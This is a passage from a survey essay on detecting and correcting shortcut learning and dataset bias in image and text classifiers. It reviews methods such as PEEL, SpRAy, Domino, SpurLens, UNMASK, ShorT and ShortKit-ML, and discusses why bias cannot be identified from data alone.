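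In Alavi's results for UrbanCars, for example, accuracy under ordinary training was 8.3 points lower when only the background was misleading and 10.1 points lower when only the co-occurring object was. With Just Train Twice, the first loss shrank to 1.2 points and the second grew to 16.4. That increase is not much larger than the noise, since the second figure varied by about 5 points between three runs. Group DRO and last-layer retraining reduced both losses.

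*Peel, Don't Whack*, which appeared in November, explains the effect with a simplified model in which every clue casts a vote. If a clue agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training examples, its vote is worth

$$s=\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Clues that point to the right label add to a total, clues that point to the wrong one subtract from it, and the model is right when the total is positive. Adding the clues this way assumes that they are independent once the label is known.

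In the cow photographs, shape is right 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.2, and the background is right 95% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.9. If the photographs also carry a photo agency's logo that suggests the right animal 85% of the time, the logo has a weight of 1.7. For a cow on sand with a helpful logo, the total is 2.2 − 2.9 + 1.7 = 1.0, so the model is right. If a developer removes the logo's influence, the total becomes 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the model calls the cow a camel because the logo no longer offsets the misleading sand.

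At the same time, predictions for the group in which both background and logo mislead move closer to being correct. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut's influence never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can ruin accuracy on other groups. The developer need not remove every shortcut, provided the intended feature outweighs all the remaining ones.

Real networks roughly followed the rule. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut, then retrained networks on pictures with one or both shortcuts replaced at random. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

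| Clue randomised | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

### Peeling off shortcuts one at a time

The method built on this theory is called PEEL, for propose, edit, evaluate, learn:

1. Propose ways of editing the pictures that should not change the label, such as swapping the background.
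2. Apply each edit and measure how far it moves the model's confidence, compared with harmless edits such as a slight change of brightness.
3. Inspect a sample of the edits that matter, and reject any kind that too often alters the object itself.
4. Retrain on pictures edited in the remaining ways, and start again until no new edit moves the model much.

Inspecting the edits matters because a few bad ones can undo the benefit. When Alavi randomised only the background and let 5% of the edits swap the bird for one of the other kind without changing the label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

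In a second version, language and image models suggest the edits by comparing pictures the classifier gets wrong with pictures it confidently gets right. Alavi preregistered a prediction that this version would name the true shortcut on at least four of five datasets, and that at least half of the explanations it confirmed would be correct. The prediction failed because the method succeeded on only two datasets under the strict rule, which counted an explanation as correct only if it contained a word from a fixed list. Under a more lenient rule that ignored plural endings, preregistered as a secondary measure, the method succeeded on four.

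Most of the difference is spelling. The method gave "watermarks" and "animals" where the list had "watermark" and "animal". More worrying, the statistical test in step 2 was meant to reject false explanations, but it rejected none of the 89 it could check in the first round. It also accepted 10 of 30 placebo edits, which swapped a background for another of the same kind. Alavi then required real edits to beat a placebo. Every real first-round edit still passed and no placebo did, but Alavi added this requirement after the results were known.

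Removing a shortcut is also harder than naming it. Alavi could make exact edits to Waterbirds and UrbanCars images using the parts the benchmarks were built from. A developer with ordinary photographs would need software to generate the edits. The next table compares the two methods with ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method from Zheng and colleagues that looks for shortcuts in a trained model's internal features and needs class labels but no group labels. Spawrious is a set of dog pictures whose locations change between training and testing, and it has an easier and a harder version. The figures are again worst-group accuracies from Alavi's runs.

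| Dataset | Ordinary training | ShortcutProbe | PEEL, exact edits | PEEL, generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 85.6 | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 72.0 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | 82.4 | – | 42.8 |
| Spawrious, easier | 55.1 | 55.1 | – | 73.2 |
| Spawrious, harder | 34.1 | 32.7 | – | 46.5 |

Exact edits worked better than every competing method, including last-layer retraining with group labels, but they amount to reversing the steps used to build the benchmark. Generated edits did worse than ShortcutProbe on three datasets and better on Spawrious. Generated edits rarely damaged the object, but more often failed to follow the instruction. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits on the bird and car datasets changed the type of background.

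ShortcutProbe's gains came with a drop in average accuracy on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.1%. It may have failed on Spawrious because the held-out pictures came from the same locations as the training pictures, so the classifier made almost no mistakes on them and there was little evidence of a shortcut.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also published in November, presents CHORD, a method that looks for that sign in other networks. CHORD describes every training example with the classifier's frozen features and with those of several networks trained for other purposes. In each description, it flags examples that lie closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own. It then shrinks the classifier features in which flagged and unflagged examples differ, and keeps the flagged examples that move back to their own class. Finally, it retrains the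 last layer on batches that are half these examples and half typical ones.

CHORD had the highest worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks among the compared methods that use no information about the bias. Like other forms of last-layer retraining, it works only if the frozen network has kept the intended feature.

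## 2019 onward: searching for biases nobody has named

Most of the repairs above start from a suspected source of bias, such as a background, a negation word or a hospital. Since 2019 researchers have also built tools to find such sources. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts methods for detecting shortcuts into four families, which use a model's performance, altered inputs, explanations of its answers, or causal analysis. How much the user has to know beforehand also matters in practice. Some tools need only a trained model and its data. Others need a label for each patient's age or sex, so somebody must already have named the possible bias, and the tool can only help establish whether it matters.

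### Sorting the explanations

A heatmap shows which pixels contributed to one answer, but nobody can study thousands of them. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to find the copyright tag on horse pictures, sorts the heatmaps first:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size.
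3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which works from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
4. Look for a large jump between one eigenvalue and the next, a sign of well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect the few groups that stand out.

SpRAy sorted the heatmaps for the older of the two horse classifiers into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted wooden hurdles, and the other two highlighted the tag, split because some pictures were portrait and others landscape. SpRAy evidently groups heatmaps by where the important pixels are, so it should work best for a cue that appears in the same place across pictures.

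The same analysis showed that the neural network was using the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed it by changing how they padded the pictures, which strongly changed the network's output. SpRAy alone could not have confirmed it, because a separate group of heatmaps shows only that the model treats some pictures differently. A person also has to decide whether a clue is fair, such as hurdles in a picture of a horse.

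### A test with planted shortcuts

Published cases like the copyright tag are successes, and nobody counts the times someone looked at a heatmap and noticed nothing. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured such failures by planting the shortcuts themselves. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added either a small hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class.

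They then checked that the model had learned to rely on the cue by adding the cue to pictures the model had assigned to other classes and counting how often its prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. A model that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the cue, and one that switched less than 10% of the time for every cue counted as normal.

With both kinds of model, the researchers could test whether an explanation method marks the cue when the cue is in the picture and the model relies on it. They could also test whether explanations of the faulty model differ from those of the normal one on pictures without the cue, and whether the method wrongly marks the cue when the model ignores it.

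Heatmaps revealed the tag and the stripes in pictures that contained them, but were less effective for the blur. On pictures without the cue, none of the methods could reliably distinguish the faulty model from the normal one. An engineer who did not know about the tag and happened to inspect pictures without it would therefore have no reliable way to detect the fault. Heatmaps also raised false alarms by marking cues that the model did not use.

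Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw only the model's answers, as a control. Others also saw heatmaps, the training pictures that had most influenced an answer, or scores for how much the model relied on named concepts. Only the concept scores helped people detect the model's reliance on spurious cues, and only when people had been warned and the cues were visible. These scores also require someone to name the concept first.

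*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. Both could be right if heatmaps contain information that people fail to notice. The padding case supports this, because clustering revealed a pattern that the researchers had missed in their own inspection. Adebayo's results are therefore stronger evidence against showing people heatmaps one at a time than against analysing a whole set by computer.

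A recent successor to SpRAy gets more out of the heatmaps by assuming more. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare three models: the one under examination, one trained to predict the suspect attribute, and one trained for the original task on data roughly balanced for that attribute. They divide each picture into a grid and rank the squares by their importance to each model, which gives the lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ respectively. The score for a picture is

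$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(r_{u\mid w},\, r_{v\mid w}\big),$$

where $r_{u\mid w}$ is what remains of $u$ after subtracting the part that $w$ predicts. A high score means that the examined model and the attribute model favour the same regions for reasons that the balanced model does not share. Achara and colleagues then group pictures by the regions responsible, so that a cue found in only some of them does not vanish in an average. The method shows where a shortcut lies, but only for an attribute that someone has already labelled.

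### Sorting the examples

Another approach groups the examples and looks for groups, called slices, on which the model does badly. In 2020 Nimit Sohoni and colleagues introduced GEORGE, which trains a model in the ordinary way and uses its internal representations of the training examples to divide each class into clusters. One cluster of cow images, for example, might contain mostly cows on sand. GEORGE then treats the clusters as group labels and trains a second model with group DRO, the method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The clusters were useful but imperfect substitutes for true group labels. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of about 76% with the clusters, compared with about 91% with the true labels.

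GEORGE only numbers its clusters, whereas Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues presented in 2022, also describes them. Domino uses a network trained on images and text to place both in a common space. It then looks for clusters of images that are close together in that space and share a correct label and a pattern of wrong predictions, and describes each cluster with the nearest phrase. The researchers built 1,235 test cases with known slices. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced a slice's exact name in 35% of cases.

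A slice shows which examples a model handles badly, but not why. Blurred photographs, for example, can form a slice even if the model has learned no shortcut. Searching for clusters of mistakes also can't reveal a shortcut that causes none. If every cow in the collection stood on grass, a model that judged by the ground would make no errors. The skin-lesion pictures had this problem, because no cancer in them had a coloured patch. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that human experts found meaning in the shortcuts its unlabelled search detected, but a person still has to make that judgement.

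### Asking a language model for suspects

Language models know a great deal about which things tend to occur together, so they can suggest cues that nobody has marked in the data. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, used this to test models that answer questions about images:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a target object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Further questions to GPT-4 remove unsuitable ones, including parts of the target, such as the screen of a laptop.
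2. An object detector scores every image for each remaining cue.
3. For each cue, the researchers take equal numbers of images with the highest and lowest scores.
4. They ask the model under test whether the target is in each image, in three different wordings.
5. They calculate the gap

$$P(\text{“yes”}\mid\text{target, cue}) - P(\text{“yes”}\mid\text{target, no cue})$$

and report the cue with the largest one.

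Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as warehouses. Across the objects in COCO, a large photograph collection, GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate fell from 88.0% with the strongest cue to 67.6% without it. In images that did not contain the target, the strongest cues made GPT-4o-mini 26 times as likely to report seeing it. Using the prompt to tell a model about the cue did not help much.

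Choosing the largest of many measured gaps in accuracy exaggerates its size. Suppose a model recognises an object 80% of the time whatever else is in the picture, and someone compares 50 images with a cue and 50 without. The true gap is zero, but the measured gap will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the largest of 20 independent gaps will average about 15 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found more than chance would produce, so the effect is real, but its size is less certain.

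The two sets of photographs also differ in more than the cue, since a hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore object that SpurLens measures a correlation, not the cue's own contribution. Their method for text, UNMASK, also begins with a search, then tests a cue by rewriting sentences without it. In the search, a language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false. A program runs that code on thousands of examples and keeps a pattern only if it predicts a label in two separate parts of the data.

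Before any rewriting, UNMASK applies a screen that needs little compute. It checks whether the model chooses the label a cue points to unusually often in examples where that label is wrong. Only cues that pass this screen go on to the edits.

The later stages matter because a strong clue in the data may have no effect on the model. One pattern in MultiNLI combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The pattern made one label's odds about ten times higher, yet the test did not show that either BERT or RoBERTa used it. A search of the data alone would have ranked this pattern near the top.

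The edits can also miss a model's reliance on superficial cues. In film reviews, the search found words that strongly predicted the verdict. Thirteen of them occurred often enough to test, and removing any of these while keeping the verdict had no significant effect on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right outcome because such words express what the model should detect. But a rewritten review still expresses the same opinion in other words, and BERT may use those words just as superficially. The test shows only that BERT did not depend on the particular words removed.

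In online comments labelled as toxic or acceptable, the search found six of the eight identity groups that people had marked, without access to those marks. An older word-counting method listed insults but none of the identity groups. Using UNMASK's patterns as groups, the researchers retrained BERT's last layer and reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training and a published 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. But when they instead trained a model alongside a biased one, the word-counting method's list gave the better result, 69.3% against 66.0%.

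UNMASK can find only patterns that a short rule can express, such as a count of exclamation marks. It would probably miss the house style of a news agency.

### What different models can learn from the same data

Searching one model's behaviour can reveal only the shortcuts that model uses. Shortcut hull learning, published in *Nature Communications* in July 2025, instead examines the dataset by training many kinds of model on it.

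Its formal idea is to describe features in terms of probability instead of pixels. A feature is then any way of dividing up the possible inputs, whether it concerns colour, outline or something with no name. If $X$ is an input and $Y$ its label, a feature $S$ other than the intended one offers a complete shortcut when some rule $g$ satisfies

$$P\big(Y = g(S(X))\big) = 1$$

for data from the same source. The shortcut hull is the minimal set of shortcut features in the dataset. Nobody can list every possible $S$ for a photograph, so the method uses a suite of models with different inductive biases, meaning different tendencies in what they learn. One design may find a local texture easiest to learn and another the overall arrangement, and together they should reveal more than any one of them.

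The logic is clearest when a model should be unable to do the task. For example, a network that looks only at small patches and ignores how they are arranged should be unable to classify pictures by a property that no patch reveals. If it can, the pictures must contain some other clue.

Topology, the study of what stays the same when a shape is stretched or bent without tearing, supplies properties of this kind. *TopoPerception* (2025), a later paper from the same team, lists three for flat images: whether parts are connected, how many holes there are, and what lies inside or outside. A small patch of a long, winding line does not show whether the line closes. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple type of network with a limited view could not determine whether a figure was connected.

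The team used shortcut hull learning to build a topological dataset that it described as free of shortcuts, then compared network designs on it. Convolutional networks, which many researchers considered weak at using a whole image, did better than transformers. If the dataset does lack shortcuts, that opinion may have come partly from tests that contained local clues.

The claim that the dataset is shortcut-free is stronger than a finite set of models can prove. The suite can expose a clue that at least one of its models learns, but a clue that none of them learns stays in the data, like the traces in SWAG that BERT later learned. The claim is more plausible for topology than for most tasks because the correct answer has an exact definition, which a category such as "cow" lacks, and a program draws the pictures, so the designers can vary everything else.

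Shortcuts can also predict labels that are defined by topology. *Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification* (2026) studies models that identify the type of knot in a closed curve. The type stays the same however the curve bends or grows, but if the knots of one type in a dataset were larger, a model could do well by measuring size. The paper tests which simple geometric measurements carry information about the label. According to the paper, a high score on this test does not prove that a model will use the measurement, and a low score does not rule out more complicated shortcuts.

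### Information that a model has but may not use

Models for reading X-rays often contain information about a patient's age, sex or race, although nobody trained them to predict these attributes. To test for an attribute, researchers commonly freeze the model and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the model's internal representation of each image. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes the attribute.

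Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, wanted to know whether encoding does any harm. Age is a difficult case because many diseases really are more common in older people, so some use of age may be justified. They therefore counted the use of an attribute as a shortcut if it affected fairness without improving accuracy much. Their test, ShorT, changes the amount of encoding and watches what happens:

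1. Give the diagnostic model a second output that predicts age from the same internal features.
2. Multiply the training signal from that output by a chosen number. A positive number makes the features more informative about age, and a negative one removes such information.
3. Train five models at each of 25 settings.
4. Freeze each model and measure how accurately a new probe predicts age from its features.
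5. Measure how much the model's rates of correct and false alarms change with age, and check whether the models that encode less age are also fairer.

The last step computes the rank correlation between the probe's error and the unfairness. A negative value means that models with less information about age treated patients of different ages more equally. The researchers ran the test on effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, using the original data and two versions that left out selected patients. They also ran it on acne in a model for skin conditions.

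| Task and data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, made more biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The middle two rows are the best evidence for the method, because the researchers knew which result to expect. They also show that a model's encoding of age is, by itself, weak evidence of bias. Among models whose probes predicted age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age when the models were trained on the balanced data, and by about 47% when they were trained on the biased data.

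The finding on acne is less certain. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues conclude that a shortcut probably did not cause the skin model's poor results for older patients. But the correlation is almost the same as for the original effusion data, where they do report a shortcut. Although the two results fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 significance threshold, the difference between them is well within chance. A small effect in acne could have gone undetected.

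ShorT also found that a model for detecting enlarged hearts was less fair the more strongly it encoded race, and that some retrained versions were fairer than the original without being less accurate. The test can show whether a shortcut has a detectable effect, but not how much it contributes. It also requires control over training, so a hospital could not apply it to a finished product.

Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, likewise compare differently trained versions of a model. Using cancer data from many sources, they train one version without any data from one source and another with only some of that source's diagnoses, then measure how the model's behaviour shifts. The shift is meant to capture any association the second version has learned between the source and those diagnoses.

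### Thirteen detectors and a vote

With so many detectors available, a developer might run several and see whether they agree. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, put more than 20 in one software package and compared 13. These 13 need only a model's internal descriptions of the images, called embeddings, together with the task labels and a label for a suspect attribute. The package treats a shortcut as present when

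$$I(E; A \mid Y) > 0,$$

which means that the embedding $E$ still carries information about the attribute $A$ once the task label $Y$ is known. This is a definition of encoding. It says nothing about what the model does with the information.

The detectors produce different kinds of score, so the package gives each of them its own threshold $\tau_m$ and counts votes. With $|M|$ detectors and scores $s_m$, the overall risk is the share that exceed their thresholds:

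$$R = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M} \mathbf{1}[s_m > \tau_m].$$

To check the detectors against a known answer, the researchers generated random embeddings and shifted a few of the numbers in them so that two groups differed by $\delta$ standard deviations. They could run only 12 of the 13 detectors on these data, because the other needs at least two attributes. They counted seven or more votes as high agreement.

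| Size of the shift | Votes out of 12 | High agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shortcut) | at least 3 | no |
| 0.2 | 5 | no |
| 0.5 | 7 to 8 | yes |
| 0.8 to 2.0 | 8 | yes |

Three detectors reported a shortcut in every test where there was none. The first looks for a direction in the embeddings that separates the groups, the second looks for small parts of an embedding that are enough to reveal the group, and the third, demographic parity, compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. Four others never reported a shortcut, however large the shift. Three of these rely on how errors develop during training and one on differences in error rates. The test data were random numbers that no model had produced, so they contained little of the information these methods need.

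The other five detectors' votes changed with the data. Because three detectors always voted in favour and four always voted against, the rule of seven votes out of 12 required four of those five to vote in favour. The rule produced no false alarms, but it missed the smallest shift.

The rule's meaning also depends on embedding length. The table's figures are for embeddings of 128 numbers. At 256, a fourth detector, which uses geometric distances, reported a shortcut in every dataset without one. At 512, a fifth, which uses frequencies, did the same, and two more votes were then enough for high agreement.

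Cajas and colleagues then ran all 13 detectors on two collections of chest X-rays, using embeddings from seven models for one collection and four for the other. Between 5 and 8 of the 13 detectors indicated that a model encoded sex, age or race. Excluding the three that always give a positive result, the count was 2 to 5 out of 10, which the researchers call moderate agreement.

Even the lower count may be too high. On the second collection, for three of the four models, the only two remaining votes for race came from a clustering method and the frequency detector, which had failed the test with no shortcut when embeddings had 512 numbers. At least one of these models produces embeddings of 768 numbers. The geometric detector had failed the same test at 256 numbers and above, yet it detected nothing in any of the X-rays. A detector's performance on random numbers is evidently a poor guide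 to its performance on real embeddings.

Age and race also received the same votes within every model, although the two attributes divide the patients very differently. The researchers blame the yes-or-no thresholds, which erase differences in strength. Some detectors may instead have responded to a general property of the embeddings, in which case they would have voted the same way for almost any division of the patients. Shuffling the patients' labels at random and repeating the test would help distinguish between the two explanations.

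The results were different for the portraits in CelebA, where hair colour, make-up and perceived attractiveness are all linked to sex. Of the 13 detectors, 10 reported each link, or 7 of 10 without the unreliable three. The clustering method that had reported bias in nearly all the X-rays reported none in the portraits, while two statistical and geometric tests did the opposite. The paper's text describes all three training-based detectors as active on these pictures, but its results table shows only one.

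Cajas and colleagues argue that this disagreement is informative because the detectors respond to different forms of encoding. Probes easily found sex in most of the X-ray models but never race, and they infer that information about race is more spread out. This is plausible, since other teams have trained networks to predict race from X-rays. But a detector that finds race where a probe does not may also be wrong, and the vote count cannot show which explanation is right.

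Agreement is strong evidence only if the detectors tend to be wrong on different occasions. Suppose five detectors each raise a false alarm 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least four will raise one together in about one of every 2,200 datasets, but if they all make the same mistakes, this will happen in one of every ten. The ShortKit-ML detectors share the same embeddings, patients and attribute labels. If the women in a sample were X-rayed on a different machine from the men, several detectors could pick up the difference between machines and report that the model encodes sex. Adding more detectors of the same kind would increase the number that agree without adding much evidence.

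Even independent detectors would not show whether a model uses the information they find. A chest X-ray shows a patient's anatomy, so a good description of it will probably reveal the patient's sex, whether or not the diagnosis depends on sex. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that encoding information does not prove that a model relies on it or that it causes harm, and they present their result as a reason to investigate further. The results with ShorT support that caution. Showing that a model uses the information requires changing that information and observing a change in the model's answers, as UNMASK does by editing the text and ShorT does by retraining the model.

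Instead of taking a vote among unreliable detectors, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes building a separate detector for each suspected cue in COVID-19 X-rays and certifying it before use. The detectors showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, comes from the same Spanish region as the DeGrave team's second dataset, on which networks had learned cues that failed elsewhere. A collection in which sharpness and contrast don't predict the diagnosis can still contain other cues that do, such as the letters in the corner of the film.

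## Why no single way of diagnosing dataset bias has been accepted

By late 2026, researchers had dozens of ways to look for dataset bias, but none had become standard. This is partly because it is logically impossible to test for bias using the dataset alone.

### Two tasks with the same data

Suppose that all 500 cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass and all 500 camels on sand, and that the labels are just 0 and 1. One customer wants to use the collection to train a program that recognises animals, and another wants to train one that recognises habitats. The ground is a shortcut for the first customer, while the animal is a shortcut for the second. A diagnostic procedure that uses only the photographs and labels has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict, which will be wrong for one customer. Randomising the verdict doesn't help, because a procedure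 that identifies the ground as the shortcut with probability $p$, and the animal otherwise, is wrong with probability $p$ for the habitat customer and $1-p$ for the animal customer, and these probabilities add up to 1.

The argument does not apply to a procedure that lists everything that predicts the label, including both ground and shape, and leaves the decision to a person, as several of the search tools do. The argument also assumes that the labels are bare numbers. A person or a language model can use the word "cow" to infer a good deal about what the designers wanted, but this requires knowledge from outside the data, and names can be ambiguous. "Waterbird" could mean a kind of bird or any bird on water.

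Perfect ties are rare, and one might hope that exceptions would settle the matter. If shape always matched the label and the ground did so only 95% of the time, a procedure could trust the feature with no exceptions. That rule fails when some labels are wrong, or when the intended feature is itself an imperfect guide, as many signs of disease are. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two yes-or-no features:

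| Which features match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only feature 1 | 11.25% |
| Only feature 2 | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two different histories produce exactly these figures. In one, feature 1 causes the label and matches it 75% of the time. Feature 2 is a by-product that matches the label 80% of the time in one data source and 90% in another, which averages to 85% in an equal mix of the two. The top row is 0.75 × 0.85. In the other history, feature 2 is the cause and matches the label 85% of the time, while feature 1 is the by-product and matches it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other, which averages to 75%. The product is the same, and so are the other three rows. Collecting more examples from the same mixture would measure the four percentages more precisely, but it wouldn't show which history is correct.

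Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for essentially any such mixture of sources, some other process would generate the same data with different features as the intended ones. They define the intended features as the direct causes of the label, though they acknowledge that the literature has no single definition.

Lin and colleagues also tested the point on coloured digits. In the usual version, shape is the intended feature and colour the misleading one. They built a second version with these roles reversed. The figures are percentage accuracies on test data where the misleading feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

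| Method | Extra information | Shape intended | Colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failures | None | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | None | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Source of each example | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the intended feature alone | The answer | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL infers the sources with the help of a first, biased model, and assumes that whatever this model picked up is the shortcut. Results on the usual digits alone would therefore wrongly suggest that EIIL had solved the problem. Invariant risk minimisation worked on both versions of the digits because it uses source labels, which make it possible to tell which feature is the shortcut.

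Source labels help only if the misleading link varies between sources. They would not have exposed the patient positioning that DeGrave and colleagues found in both of their COVID-19 datasets. Where nobody has recorded the source, Lin and colleagues propose inferring it from each example's date or place, and derive the conditions under which this works.

### Equal scores, different models

The same ambiguity affects trained models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on a held-out test. Those models may behave quite differently on other data.

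They contrast this with cases where the shortcut improves the held-out score. Surgeons, for example, draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous. Their judgement may rest on information that the photograph lacks, so the best-scoring model has to use the ink. Two models trained in the same way should then share the fault. In an underspecified case, the shortcut and the intended feature score equally well, so which one a model uses can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers at the start of training.

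D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Their accuracy on the test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the original pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

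The evidence from undamaged photographs is weaker. On ObjectNet, the pictures of household objects in unusual positions, the copies averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. This spread is larger than chance would produce but hardly matters to a user. Pairs of copies gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase was inevitable, because two models that are usually wrong can be wrong in many different ways. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on images from familiar cameras, though only 287 test images came from the new camera.

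Because of underspecification, an audit of a dataset can show which shortcuts are available but not which one a model will learn. Findings from an audit of one model may also not hold for the next model trained on the same data.

### What each method brings in from outside

If the data alone can't identify the shortcut, every working method must rely on something besides the data, and the main families of methods rely on different things.

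| Method | Outside information | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset test | A second dataset for the same task | Both datasets share the bias |
| Worst-group accuracy | A label for the suspect feature | Nobody suspected the right feature |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The source of each example | The shortcut is equally reliable in every source |
| Partial-input test | A judgement that the remaining input is too little | The remaining input supports a reasonable answer |
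| Editing the input | A judgement that the edit should not change the label | The edit also changes something that matters |
| Learning from a first model's mistakes | An assumption that models learn the shortcut first | The first model learns the intended feature |

The judgements in the middle column are easy to overlook because they often seem obvious. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an invariance test as one that varies a property the analyst believes is causally irrelevant to the label. The test's validity depends on that belief. The correction that Ong Ly and colleagues proposed failed on heart tracings, probably because scrambling left some medically useful information that they had assumed it would remove.

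Fields also differ in what information they can get. Camera-trap researchers know which camera took each picture. People who write multiple-choice questions can be fairly confident that the options alone should not be enough to answer them. A hospital with one scanner and no partner hospital has neither advantage, though its doctors may know that a metal token in the corner of an X-ray has nothing to do with pneumonia.

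The logical argument rules out an automatic test, but researchers could still have agreed on a procedure that requires outside information. For instance, they could have required every benchmark to have a written statement of its intended feature and examples from two independent sources. The reasons no such rule exists lie in what researchers want a test to find and what they get credit for.

### What counts as spurious

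Gardner and colleagues proposed a statistical definition for tests of language understanding, under which any single word that helps predict the label is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examines this definition using the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review, so both count as spurious. But other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, while it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also keeps the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

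That second observation leads to a causal definition: a feature's link with the label is spurious if changing the feature would leave the correct label as it was. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a requirement for models. Let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if some property, such as the type of food, had the value $z$. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to the property if

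$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for every pair of values. A task-based definition, the one in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, starts from a list of features that the designers consider relevant and calls every other correlation with the label spurious.

| Feature | Statistical | Causal | Task-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pizza" in a positive review | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
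| "Amazing" in a positive review | Spurious | Genuine | Genuine |
| "Not" in a contradiction | Spurious | Genuine | Depends on the designers |

The last row matters most because the link between negation and contradiction in SNLI started much of the research on bias in language datasets. Inserting "not" into a hypothesis often changes whether it contradicts the premise, so negation is not spurious under the causal definition. Most researchers would still object to a model that treats the word itself as a sign of contradiction. Eisenstein points out that neither the statistical nor the causal definition can account for this objection, since both treat a negation and an adjective the same way. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in language tasks, features like negation, on which the label does depend, are more common than those on which it doesn't. A model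 that learned to ignore them would give wrong answers.

The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Eisenstein constructs a small grammar in which negated and plain sentences are equally common under each label. Neither "not" nor "delicious" then predicts the label on its own, so the data pass a statistical test for bias, though changing either word reverses the meaning. This requires several probabilities in the grammar to balance exactly. In real text they almost never do, so nearly every word predicts the label at least slightly, and somebody has to decide which of these links are dangerous. Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without knowledge of the subject.

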